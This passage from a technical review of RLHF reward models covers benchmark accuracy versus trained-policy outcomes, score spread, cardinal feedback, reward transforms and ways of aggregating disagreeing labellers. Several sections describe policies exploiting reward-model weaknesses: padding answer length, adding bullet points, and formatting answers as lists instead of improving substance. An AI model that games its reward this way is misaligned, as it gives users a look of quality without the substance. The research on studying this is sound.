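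One reason is the effect of score spread that Razin and colleagues found, which no form of accuracy measures. Shang and colleagues add that some ranking errors help. Suppose the best response is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the rest −1, and the policy produces the mediocre response much more often than the best. Training on the true reward first makes the mediocre response dominant, and the policy can then stay near it for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy moves directly to the best one. This reward model is correct by top-choice accuracy but has lower pairwise accuracy, because it doesn't score the mediocre response above the bad ones. The proof uses a simplified policy in which the responses share no features. If the mediocre and best responses are similar, learning one can help the policy learn the other.

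The same effect appeared when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. When the policy earned half a point for each instruction, it sometimes learned only the easier one. In those cases, rewarding it only for following both could teach it both. When the two instructions were about equally easy at the start, both reward schemes tended to work.

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to modify top-choice accuracy. Their version does not count an error if every worse response scores below the policy's average, because training generally won't make those responses more common. This change usually improved the predictions and led to better choices of reward model, but the correlations stayed below 0.4. The modified metric also treats a reward model as correct when the best response scores below average too, even though training would then tend to make that response rarer. Giving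 more weight to responses the policy was likely to produce did not consistently help.

A metric can also cover several top responses instead of only the first or the whole list. *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes selecting a given fraction of responses, those the reward model scores highest, and dividing their average true quality by the average for all responses. For example, responses A to E might have true qualities of 1.0, 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. At a fraction of 40%, a reward model that puts A and B in the top two scores 1.83, while one that puts A and E there scores 0.96, slightly worse than choosing at random. The order of A and B does not affect the score, but a bad response in the top two lowers it.

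For generative reward models, the soundness of the reasoning behind a verdict may predict policy quality better than the accuracy of the verdict itself. *R-Align* (2026) compared the accuracy of such models on three benchmarks with the performance of policies trained against them, and found correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38. A score that also required sound reasoning had a correlation of 0.95 on one benchmark. The researchers had trained some of the reward models to reason well, so the result may be weaker for models trained in other ways.

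## Reward model benchmarks checked against trained policies

Few developers can train a policy against every reward model they might use, so many choose one by its score on a public benchmark. Several benchmark papers have tested whether a higher score leads to better results. Benchmark scores often predict best-of-n results well, but they predict reinforcement learning results poorly. None of the tests shows a clear advantage for top-choice accuracy over pairwise accuracy.

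### Human votes on nine trained policies

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One part has 16,038 pairs of responses with votes from users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. The other has 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, and a program checks whether each response is correct.

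To find out which metrics matter, the researchers used nine popular reward models to build nine DPO datasets. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the reward model's highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and a response from a random position in its ranking became the rejected one. The researchers trained one policy on each dataset and put all nine on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes over six days.

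The policies turned out fairly similar. The best had an Arena score of 1216 and the worst 1172, so users would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time. The original Llama model scored 1178, slightly above four of the nine trained policies. Among these reward models, those that scored higher on the older RewardBench tended to produce worse policies.

Pairwise accuracy on human votes predicted the Arena scores better than any other metric. Frick and colleagues found that on the prompts with checkable answers, pairwise accuracy predicted the Arena scores somewhat better than best-of-32 results did. The table gives correlations calculated from the scores they published for each reward model.

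| Metric | Pearson's correlation with Arena score |
|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy on human votes, hard prompts | 0.71 |
| Pairwise accuracy on correct and incorrect responses | 0.60 |
| Best-of-32 performance on the same prompts | 0.59 |
| Agreement with people's ranking of 20 language models, hard prompts | −0.05 |

The two metrics based on correctness are nearly tied, so the source of the labels seems to matter more than whether the metric is top-choice or pairwise. Human votes had an advantage because the outcome also came from votes on Chatbot Arena. With only nine reward models, even the gap between 0.71 and 0.60 could be due to chance.

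The last row concerns rankings of language models, not of responses, so it isn't evidence against ranking responses well. The reward model judges thousands of pairs of responses, the researchers rank the language models by how often each wins, and Spearman's correlation compares that ranking with the one from human votes. Errors on individual responses largely average out. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the highest correlation of the nine on hard prompts, at 0.95, but the lowest pairwise accuracy, at 57%, and its policy finished near the bottom. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* suggests that accuracy may suit choosing a reward model for training, and Spearman's correlation may suit choosing a judge to compare language models.

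A reward model's weakest areas may matter more than its average. The researchers put its scores for six categories of prompts, such as coding and mathematics, on a common scale, then tested whether its stronger or weaker categories better predicted the Arena score. For accuracy, the correlation peaked at 0.80 near the weakest category. Nearly every other metric also predicted the Arena score better when weak categories counted for more. The researchers suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. This supports using a reward model that is reliable across many kinds of prompts, but it doesn't show whether training should focus on identifying the best response to each prompt or ranking all the responses.

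Frick and colleagues caution that their results cover one base model and one offline method. The reward model scored all the responses before training began, so the policy could not find new responses that the reward model overrates. They expect PPO might require different qualities in a reward model, and that measures of overoptimization, such as the drop in quality as n grows, could be more useful there.

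### Pairwise and best-of-n tests in one benchmark

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) has a pairwise test and a best-of-n test, both built from the same kinds of responses, which GPT-4 had rated for helpfulness or harmlessness. To pass a best-of-n item, a reward model has to prefer the winning response to all the others in the list. Reward models scored about 17 points lower on this test than on pairs. Their scores also varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.12 for helpfulness compared with 0.08 on pairs.

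The researchers then had each reward model that outputs numerical scores choose one of five responses, and used three other benchmarks to assess the choices. The best-of-n test generally predicted these results better than the pairwise test, by Spearman's correlation. RewardBench predicted them poorly.

However, the best-of-n test's advantage must have been small. RMB's results include eight reward models that output numerical scores. The two tests rank these models in the same order, except for one swap between neighbours for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. With eight models, one such swap can change Spearman's correlation with any outcome by at most 0.17. The two models that swap places for helpfulness are only 0.001 apart on each test. In the mathematics benchmarks of Kim and colleagues, strict and averaged tests also ranked reward models almost identically.

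The wider spread of best-of-n scores still makes small differences between reward models easier to detect with a limited number of prompts. Zhou and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, which they considered too slow and unstable.

### RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 sampling

The largest test of this kind comes from RewardBench 2, in which a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. Malik and colleagues used new prompts because many earlier benchmarks took theirs from the same tests that developers use to evaluate finished policies, which can inflate the correlation between benchmark scores and policy scores.

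RewardBench 2 tested 113 reward models by having each choose one of 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests, which covered mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. The responses came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a model from the Allen Institute for AI that had not yet had preference training. Across the reward models, the average quality of the chosen responses had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score.

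The benchmark's factuality questions predicted the overall result best, and its mathematics questions predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well. The questions with several correct answers, which also test the gaps between scores, were less predictive. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the choice of tests, none of which directly measured the skill those questions test.

The figure of 0.87 also depends on the policy. When the researchers tried stronger policies, too many of the 16 responses were correct. Good and bad reward models then often chose equally well, and results on one test no longer predicted results on another. The researchers used the weaker Tulu model to avoid this. A developer with a strong policy and easy prompts can therefore expect a weaker relationship.

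### The plateau under PPO

Malik and colleagues then used 17 of their own reward models to train copies of the same Tulu policy with PPO. For each reward model, they tried several training settings and kept the best checkpoint. They measured the average score on nine tests, which was 54.1 before training. The table groups the reward models by starting model and training data. The best-of-16 and PPO columns use different sets of tests, so their absolute scores are not comparable.

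| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, data that matches the PPO prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, deliberately flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, data from other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

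The nine reward models in the first row produced almost equally good policies, although their benchmark scores differed by nearly 19 points. The best policy overall came from a reward model that scored only 55.5. The benchmark was useful for identifying very poor reward models, but not for ranking the decent ones.

Something other than the reward model may have limited these policies. A version of Tulu trained with DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3, close to the middle of their range. Keeping the best checkpoint also hides some differences between reward models. If the true reward rises and then falls during a run, the run is scored at its peak, so a reward model that eventually causes overoptimization can look as good as one that doesn't.

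Two papers from 2024 had already reported similar findings. According to Malik and colleagues, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* by Ivison and colleagues found that reward models with different accuracies did about equally well in PPO. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen and colleagues found that, on question-answering tasks, policies trained with moderately accurate reward models did better than those trained with the most accurate ones.

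The Tulu results support a milder version of this paradox, in which extra accuracy stops helping beyond a certain point. The nine policies are only 1.2 points apart, which is too close to show that extra accuracy does harm. If a more accurate reward model does produce a worse policy, one explanation is score spread, since even a very accurate reward model can give nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce.

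### When the reward model and the policy have different origins

The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores produced some of the worst policies. They were the ones built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model. Both come from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta and the Allen Institute trained further in different ways. Malik and colleagues call this a difference in lineage.

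Some of the reward models differ only in their starting model, which allows a direct comparison. With the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes through the data, the results were:

| Reward model built on | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, first run | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, second run | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.8 |

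The Llama-based reward models were better at choosing among the Tulu policy's own responses, so they could judge the starting policy well. The problem appeared only when PPO changed the policy. PPO with the reward model that had the highest benchmark score of the 17 raised the policy's average by 0.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for a reward model that scored 49.8 on the benchmark. The gap remained when the researchers repeated the PPO runs for the Llama-based models with a weaker KL penalty.

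It is not clear why the starting model matters so much. In a separate test with 977 prompts, Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour responses from their own starting model or its close relatives. A Llama-based reward model might therefore train a Tulu policy to imitate Llama's style without acquiring its skills, but the PPO experiments did not test this.

Training data had a smaller effect. Two Tulu-based reward models were trained only on a dataset whose prompts differed from those used in PPO, and the policies trained with them scored 57.0 and 58.5. All 17 reward models used the policy's tokenizer, which splits text into units, so the results don't cover reward models from an entirely different family, such as Qwen.

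Other benchmarks would have had the same problem. Malik and colleagues also published the 17 reward models' scores on several pairwise benchmarks, which allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of accuracy. The table gives Spearman correlations calculated from these scores.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Mostly the best of four | 0.79 | −0.04 |
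| RewardBench | Pairs | 0.73 | −0.07 |
| RM-Bench | Pairs | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| PPE, human votes | Pairs | 0.89 | 0.18 |

All four benchmarks predict best-of-16 results well, but none predicts PPO results well. RewardBench 2 falls in the middle of the pairwise benchmarks, so its best-of-four format shows no visible advantage. The benchmarks also use different prompts and responses, and 17 reward models are too few for the smaller gaps to mean much.

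The choice of statistic can hide the failure under PPO. Pearson's correlation between the RewardBench 2 score and the PPO result is 0.72, but it falls to 0.21 without one reward model that had flipped labels. That reward model scored 6.1 and produced a policy that scored 38.0. No developer would consider using it, so the lower correlation is more relevant to choosing a reward model.

### Newer checks

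NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found a similar problem when it compared reward models of several sizes, up to 72 billion parameters, for reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter policy. RewardBench scores broadly tracked the quality of the reward models, but a higher score did not reliably lead to a better result on ArenaHard, a test of responses to difficult user questions. How easily the policy could exploit the reward model mattered more. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its reward by writing longer answers, while with the largest one, answer length stayed much more stable. The policy trained with the largest reward model also got the highest style-adjusted ArenaHard score.

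Two benchmarks from 2026 test more specialised preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains pairs of generally good responses in which only one meets a particular user's wishes. Across six reward models tested with a policy of 0.5 billion parameters, pairwise accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with best-of-16 results and 0.37 with PPO results, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two earlier personalised benchmarks.

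Ma and colleagues conclude that their benchmark faithfully predicts policy quality, but six reward models are too few to support this. With so few models, a correlation of 0.37 or stronger, positive or negative, would occur about half the time even if the benchmark had no relationship to PPO results. The researchers measured each model's accuracy precisely, on about a thousand pairs in a typical subject area, but that precision does not make up for the small number of models.

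*PRMB* (2026) covers long counselling conversations. Its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with best-of-n results across four policies, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2, which was not designed for counselling. The specialised benchmark therefore added little, at least by this measure. The best-of-n results were based on how similar the chosen responses were to those of a reference counsellor, so a helpful response in different words could score poorly.

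### Why best-of-n sampling is easier to predict

A benchmark and best-of-n sampling give the reward model nearly the same task. In both, it scores a fixed list of responses, and the language models that wrote them do not change in response to the scores. A benchmark can therefore predict best-of-n results whether it tests pairs or longer lists, provided its prompts and responses resemble those in use. DPO in the PPE experiment was similar because the reward model scored every response before training began, which may explain why pairwise accuracy still predicted human votes fairly well in that experiment.

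In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the policy moves towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses unlike any in the benchmark. *R-Align*, for example, trained the same policy with two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs. However, the policy's average score on tests of reasoning, coding and conversation kept improving with Qwen3-14B but collapsed with RRM-32B.

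On one benchmark, the reward model RRM-32B reached 59% of its correct verdicts for a bad reason, such as preferring a sympathetic answer because it used bullet points. The figure for the other reward model, Qwen3-14B, was 40%. Preferring bullet points still gives the right verdict on a fixed pair if the better response happens to have them. During training, however, the policy can learn to add bullet points without becoming more sympathetic.

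Reinforcement learning results also depend on things that accuracy doesn't measure, such as score spread, the KL penalty and when training stops. Once reward models are good enough, the policies trained with them may vary little in performance, which leaves little for accuracy to predict. In the Tulu experiment, the nine well-matched reward models gave best-of-16 results that spanned almost six points, but PPO results that spanned only about one point.

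Malik and colleagues consider a benchmark a reasonable guide to choosing a ready-made reward model for best-of-n sampling. For reinforcement learning, they advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe in their own setup instead of using the finished model.

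## When the size of a utility difference matters

A developer choosing between two responses to one prompt only needs to know which is better, but deciding whether a large improvement on one prompt is worth a small loss on another also requires knowing how large the two differences are. The size of a difference also matters when a system adds several rewards together, when extra samples cost money, when a response carries a small risk of serious harm, and when people disagree.

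### One KL budget for many prompts

Reinforcement learning usually applies one KL penalty across all prompts, so the prompts share a limited amount of change. Suppose a policy has two equally likely responses to each of two prompts. The better response's reward is higher by 1.0 on the first prompt and by 0.1 on the second. With the true rewards and a $\beta$ of 0.5, exponential weighting raises the better response's probability to 88% on the first prompt and 55% on the second. Summed over the two prompts, expected reward rises by 0.39 and the KL divergence is 0.33.

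A reward model that captures only the order of responses gives no basis for treating the two prompts differently. Dividing the same divergence equally between them raises both probabilities to 78% and reduces the total gain to 0.31.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm can always select the right model from ordinal labels alone. Suppose two language models are each better on one of two prompts. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their labels are identical, so any algorithm that uses only the labels selects the same model for both, and one developer gets the wrong model. Such trade-offs between prompts occur in training. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples through a DPO run, 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with, although the average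 loss fell.

The proof assumes labels without noise. If a labeller's choices were noisy and followed the Bradley-Terry model, they would eventually reveal the sizes of the utility differences. Whitfill and Slocum reply that choice frequencies can measure how obvious an improvement is instead of how important it is. Nearly everyone would prefer a response without a spelling mistake, and nearly everyone would prefer one without dangerous medical advice, so the Bradley-Terry model would treat the two improvements as about equally large.

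Careless labelling adds to the problem, because comparisons alone can't show whether a consistent preference reflects a large difference in utility or careful labelling. If labellers check spelling more carefully than medical facts, spelling mistakes will seem to matter more.

### Asking people how much better a response is

The alternative is cardinal feedback, in which labellers report how much better one response is than another. Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected answers from five labellers on more than 25,000 pairs. For example, labellers would pay a lot to replace a spreadsheet error message given in response to a question about data structures, but little to replace one accurate explanation of the term "nuclear family" with another. The labellers said naming an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing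 a response.

For a stated amount $w$, the reward model minimizes the squared error

$$\big(\hat r(x,y') - \hat r(x,y) - w\big)^2$$

where $y'$ is the improved response. The researchers also adapted DPO to this loss and compared the result with ordinary DPO in three experiments.

The first experiment tested the trade-off with two models that differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say which model they preferred overall. The cardinal method favoured the labeller's preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the cardinal method favoured the preferred model 92% of the time and DPO 33%.

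In the second, a reward model supplied the exact gaps in reward, and the cardinal method achieved about 50% more reward than DPO. Real labellers would be less precise. The methods also use different loss functions, so the extra information may not account for the whole difference.

The third used the real payment data to train a 7-billion-parameter model. Both methods favoured the preferred response in about 51% of held-out pairs. When weighted by stated payment, the figures were 57% for the cardinal method and 53% for DPO. On pairs that differed only in style, DPO scored 67% and the cardinal method 56%. On Arena-Hard, the cardinal method won 5.9% of its comparisons and DPO won 3.8%, so both models were weak by that measure.

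The main objection to cardinal feedback is that people report the strength of their preferences unreliably. Earlier researchers avoided this kind of feedback because they expected noisy answers, different personal scales and extra mental effort. Asking labellers how much they would pay gives them a familiar unit, but the payments in this study were hypothetical. The amounts people state can also reflect how much money they have.

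Whitfill and Slocum put labellers' amounts on a common scale by dividing each amount by that labeller's standard deviation. This makes sense for measuring one developer's preferences, which is their purpose, but it would be a poor way to combine different people's interests because it removes any overall difference between someone who cares a great deal and someone who hardly cares.

### Adding several rewards

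Developers often want responses that are both helpful and harmless, and may train a separate reward model for each. Adding the scores requires a common unit, since doubling one model's scores doubles its influence. Adding them also lets a very high score on one quality make up for a poor score on the other.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, propose transforming the scores first. For each quality $i$, they choose a reference score $r_i^{\text{ref}}$ that counts as good enough for the prompt, and then maximize

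$$u(x,y) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the response beats the reference on that quality. If the judgements are independent, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the response beats the reference on every quality.

Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another does so 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw Bradley-Terry scores have the same sum. The balanced response has the higher total after transformation, because its chance of beating the reference on both is 81%, compared with 45% for the other.

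The transform also limits the reward for improving a response that is already good. Raising the chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the raw score. With a KL penalty of strength 1, this makes the response about ten times as likely relative to the other response. After the transform, the same improvement makes it only 1% more likely.

The transform needs a reference for each prompt because comparisons leave an unknown constant in each prompt's scores. This constant cancels in ordinary reinforcement learning but not inside a logarithm. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness alone, they used the 85th percentile of scores for the starting policy's responses. Applying the transform without these references made the results worse.

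With small PaLM 2 policies, the transformed rewards gave better results than the raw ones at every KL divergence tested, as judged by larger models. Policies trained with the transformed rewards also relied less on shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional. In best-of-n sampling, adding two transformed rewards worked better than adding two raw ones.

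This method assumes diminishing returns instead of measuring them. It would work poorly on tasks where an excellent response is worth far more than a good one.

### Quantile calibration

Another method makes scores comparable by discarding the size of the gaps between them. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces each score with its quantile among the starting policy's responses, counting ties as half. The paper calls the result a calibrated reward, but it depends only on the order of the scores, so it is not a calibrated utility.

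If a policy produces responses A to E equally often, their quantiles are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The list with a clear winner and four nearly equal losers gets the same values. In the earlier two-prompt example, both prompts also get the same quantiles, so the policy divides its KL budget equally and gains 0.31 instead of 0.39.

Quantiles are suitable when the goal is a high win rate. Balashankar and colleagues then apply a second transformation, which depends on how developers will use the policy. For best-of-4 sampling, they use an exponential function that puts more weight on the highest quantiles. To resist an attacker who samples repeatedly until the policy gives a harmful response, they use a function that concentrates on the lowest quantiles.

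In experiments with PaLM 2, these transformations raised the win rates for such uses by up to 3% to 8% over the best alternatives. The researchers estimated quantiles from 100 responses per prompt, which guarantees with 95% probability that all the estimates for any one prompt are within 0.14 of the true quantiles. The results concern win rate, so they don't show whether average utility also improved.

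### Costs and rare harms

Whether another sample is worth drawing depends on both the size and the unit of the scores. Suppose the compute for each extra sample is worth 0.01 in reward. Going from 4 samples to 16 adds about $0.74\sigma$ to the expected best score when scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, so the twelve extra samples are worthwhile only if $\sigma$ is above 0.16. A reward model that doubled every score would pick the same responses but make the extra samples look worthwhile whenever the true $\sigma$ was above 0.08.

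A small chance of serious harm can also make the usually preferred response worse on average. Suppose a response is worth 1 in 99.5% of cases and −1,000 in the rest, while refusing is always worth 0. A labeller who saw the outcomes would prefer the response 99.5% of the time, but its average value is about −4. A reward model could predict the 99.5% exactly, and so have no calibration error, but still score the response above refusing, because calibration error measures the accuracy of the predicted probabilities and not the size of the utility differences.

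Here a developer needs the probability of harm and the costs of both mistakes. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives the standard rule for such decisions. Applied to this example, the system should refuse if the probability of harm is at least

$$\frac{\text{cost of refusing a harmless request}}{\text{cost of refusing a harmless request} + \text{cost of causing harm}}$$

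With costs of 1 and 1,000, the threshold is about 0.1%. Ranking responses by risk would not show which ones exceed it.

Gans argues for learning accurate probabilities first and accounting for how serious each error is afterwards. Training that weights some errors more heavily can blur distinctions that a later decision needs, and developers may revise the weights. Gans's proof covers cases with two possible outcomes and requires that weighting the errors makes additional information less valuable during training. Some common weights can violate this condition. Building the weights into training can also be better if the people who use the probabilities struggle to apply the right threshold.

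### Combining people who disagree

Suppose 60% of people prefer response X to response Y by 0.1 in utility, while the other 40% prefer Y by 1.0. A majority vote picks X, but if everyone's less preferred response is worth 0, Y has a higher average utility (0.40) than X (0.06).

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which slightly helps most users but greatly harms those who need the grant.

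The labeller's income is an example of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, which is anything that affects the labels but that the reward model cannot observe. They prove that when there is hidden context, Bradley-Terry training orders responses by Borda score, which amounts to replacing each labeller's utilities with quantiles before averaging. Very strong preferences therefore count for less than they would in average utility. This can protect against a few people with extreme views, but it also gives less weight to people with a great deal at stake.

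If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, the Borda order generally matches the order of average utility. Otherwise the two orders can differ, even when the majority prefers the response with the higher average utility in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utility from comparisons affected by hidden context, no matter how many comparisons there are. Labellers may also have a reason to misreport their preferences, as voters do under the Borda count.

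They propose learning a distribution of utilities for each response, so that disagreement shows up as a wide spread. They tested this on Anthropic's data, in which some comparisons were labeled for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one on 25% of prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safeguards. Scoring each response by the first percentile of its distribution lowered this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. They tested only the reward model, not a policy trained with it. The method also requires assuming a form for the distributions, because comparisons alone don't determine them.

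### How much utility comparisons can lose

Noise in people's choices makes the problem less severe. Suppose each person follows a Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities, and choices become more consistent as a number $b$ increases:

$$P(X \succ Y) = \sigma\big(b\,(u_X - u_Y)\big)$$

With $b = 1$, people who prefer X by 0.1 choose it only 52% of the time, while those who prefer Y by 1.0 choose it 73% of the time. Y therefore wins 58% of comparisons, although most people prefer X. X wins most comparisons only if $b$ is above about 16, when people who prefer X by 0.1 choose it at least 83% of the time.

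Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the remaining loss. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the learned policy, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that a method can lose half the achievable utility. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

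$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}$$

For example, let $b$ be 5, and suppose about 20% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 80% value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. Each response then has a 50% chance of winning any comparison, because the minority's strong preferences exactly offset the majority's weak ones. The special response has an average utility of 0.20 and every other response has 0.08, but no amount of comparison data would reveal which response is special.

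Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion. It does not use reward scores. Instead it looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats more than half the time. RLHF has a weaker guarantee, even without a limit on KL divergence:

| Consistency of choices, $b$ | Lowest possible distortion, achieved by Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
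| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

With a KL limit, RLHF's worst case grows exponentially with $b$, while the guarantee for Nash learning stays the same. In the bad case for RLHF, labellers mostly compare each of two responses with a third, which the starting policy almost never produces. To fit those comparisons, the reward model misorders the first two. The KL limit stops the policy from moving to the third response, so the policy moves to the worse of the first two. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared responses come from the starting policy.

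These are worst cases, and losses in practice may be much smaller. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) measured distortion using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They treated the ratings as utilities and simulated one comparison per person for training. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the group it served worst, compared with 1.12 for the untrained policy, which chose all four coffees equally often. Nash learning did worse because optimizing for the whole population harmed some groups.

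Their own method uses what the system knows about each user, such as age or expertise, to give different groups different responses. It lowered the figure to 1.08, and they prove that it achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion for every group at once, even when the groups overlap. In the example with X and Y, a system that could tell the two kinds of people apart would give each their favourite and achieve an average utility of 0.46. It would not need to know the size of anyone's preference, because sizes matter only when people who disagree have to share a response.

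### Testing the gaps

Few benchmarks test the sizes of gaps between scores. RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, does so in a limited way through its Ties test, which has 102 questions with several correct answers each.

Some reward models with high overall scores do less well on Ties. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall score in the paper's main results, at 84, but scored 81 on Ties. A judge built on Llama 3.1 70B scored 81 overall and 91 on Ties. Training data can also make a large difference. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62 on Ties when trained on one preference dataset, 56 when trained on another, and 88 when trained on both.

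However, the test compares gaps only within a prompt. Multiplying every score on one prompt by ten would not change the result, but it would greatly increase that prompt's share of a KL budget. A reward model could therefore pass the test without scoring different prompts on a common scale.

Testing for a common scale requires utilities from outside the comparisons, such as stated payments. Whitfill and Slocum found that their cardinal method predicted held-out payments with 56% less squared error than DPO. This is some evidence that the payments contain information that the choices lack. But DPO's scores are not in units of payment, so part of the difference may come from the mismatch in units.

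## Training on the top of the list

A developer who has ranked several responses to a prompt can train a model on the whole ranking, on the choice of the best response, or on selected pairs. The loss determines how much a mistake in each part of the ranking counts.

### Three losses for one ranking

The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to longer lists. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the labeller picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on. The chance of picking a response is proportional to the exponential of its score. If the labeller's order from best to worst gives the scores $r_1, \ldots, r_K$, the probability of the whole ranking is

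$$P = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}}$$

The negative logarithm of this product is the loss for the full ranking. Keeping only the first factor gives a loss for identifying the best response. With two responses, both losses equal the Bradley-Terry loss. InstructGPT's reward model used a third option, applying the Bradley-Terry loss to every pair in the list.

Suppose a labeller ranks four responses A, B, C, D. The table gives the three losses for a model that scores them in the right order, one that swaps the top two, and one that swaps the bottom two.

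| Scores for A, B, C, D | Best response only | Full ranking | All six pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.44 | 1.16 | 1.24 |
| 2, 3, 1, 0 | 1.44 | 1.92 | 2.24 |
| 3, 2, 0, 1 | 0.44 | 2.16 | 2.24 |

The all-pairs loss rises by 1 for either mistake, while the best-response loss rises only for the mistake at the top. Training on the full ranking doesn't favour the top of the list, because its loss rises by 0.76 for the mistake at the top and by 1 for the one at the bottom. The mistake at the top raises it less because overrating B makes the labeller's first choice look less likely but the second choice, B over C and D, look more likely.

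The best-response loss still uses the other responses. With the scores in the first row, the model gives A a 64% chance of being chosen, B 24%, C 9% and D 3%. Training lowers the score of each response that isn't chosen in proportion to its chance, so when A is chosen, B's score falls most. If labellers' choices are noisy and follow the model, the rates at which they pick B, C and D eventually reveal all the gaps between scores. If the labels are noiseless, labellers always pick A, and the order of the other three remains unknown.

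*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) derives losses between these extremes by keeping the first $k$ factors, for cases where labellers pick their top $k$ responses in order. It replaces each score with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, as in DPO, so the losses train a policy directly.

### What splitting a ranking into pairs loses

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove guarantees for the full-ranking and all-pairs losses. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features and that labellers follow the Plackett-Luce model. With $n$ labelled pairs, the typical error in the predicted reward gaps, across the pairs in the data, is at most of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. When labellers rank lists of a fixed length $K$, both losses have the same rate in $n$. The bound for the full-ranking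 loss is worse by a factor of about $K^2$, but the researchers think this comes from a loose proof.

With enough data, the full-ranking loss is more precise than the all-pairs loss. The all-pairs loss treats the pairs as independent, even though a labeller who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C.

The paper's variance formulas imply that this loses little precision. If all the responses are equally good, 100 rankings give the all-pairs loss as much precision as 94 rankings give the full-ranking loss for lists of four responses, and as much as 88 for lists of nine. For the best-response loss, the corresponding figures are 39 and 14. Recording only the winner therefore discards most of the information about the scores, though some of that information concerns responses a developer may not care about. Picking a winner also takes less work than ranking nine responses.

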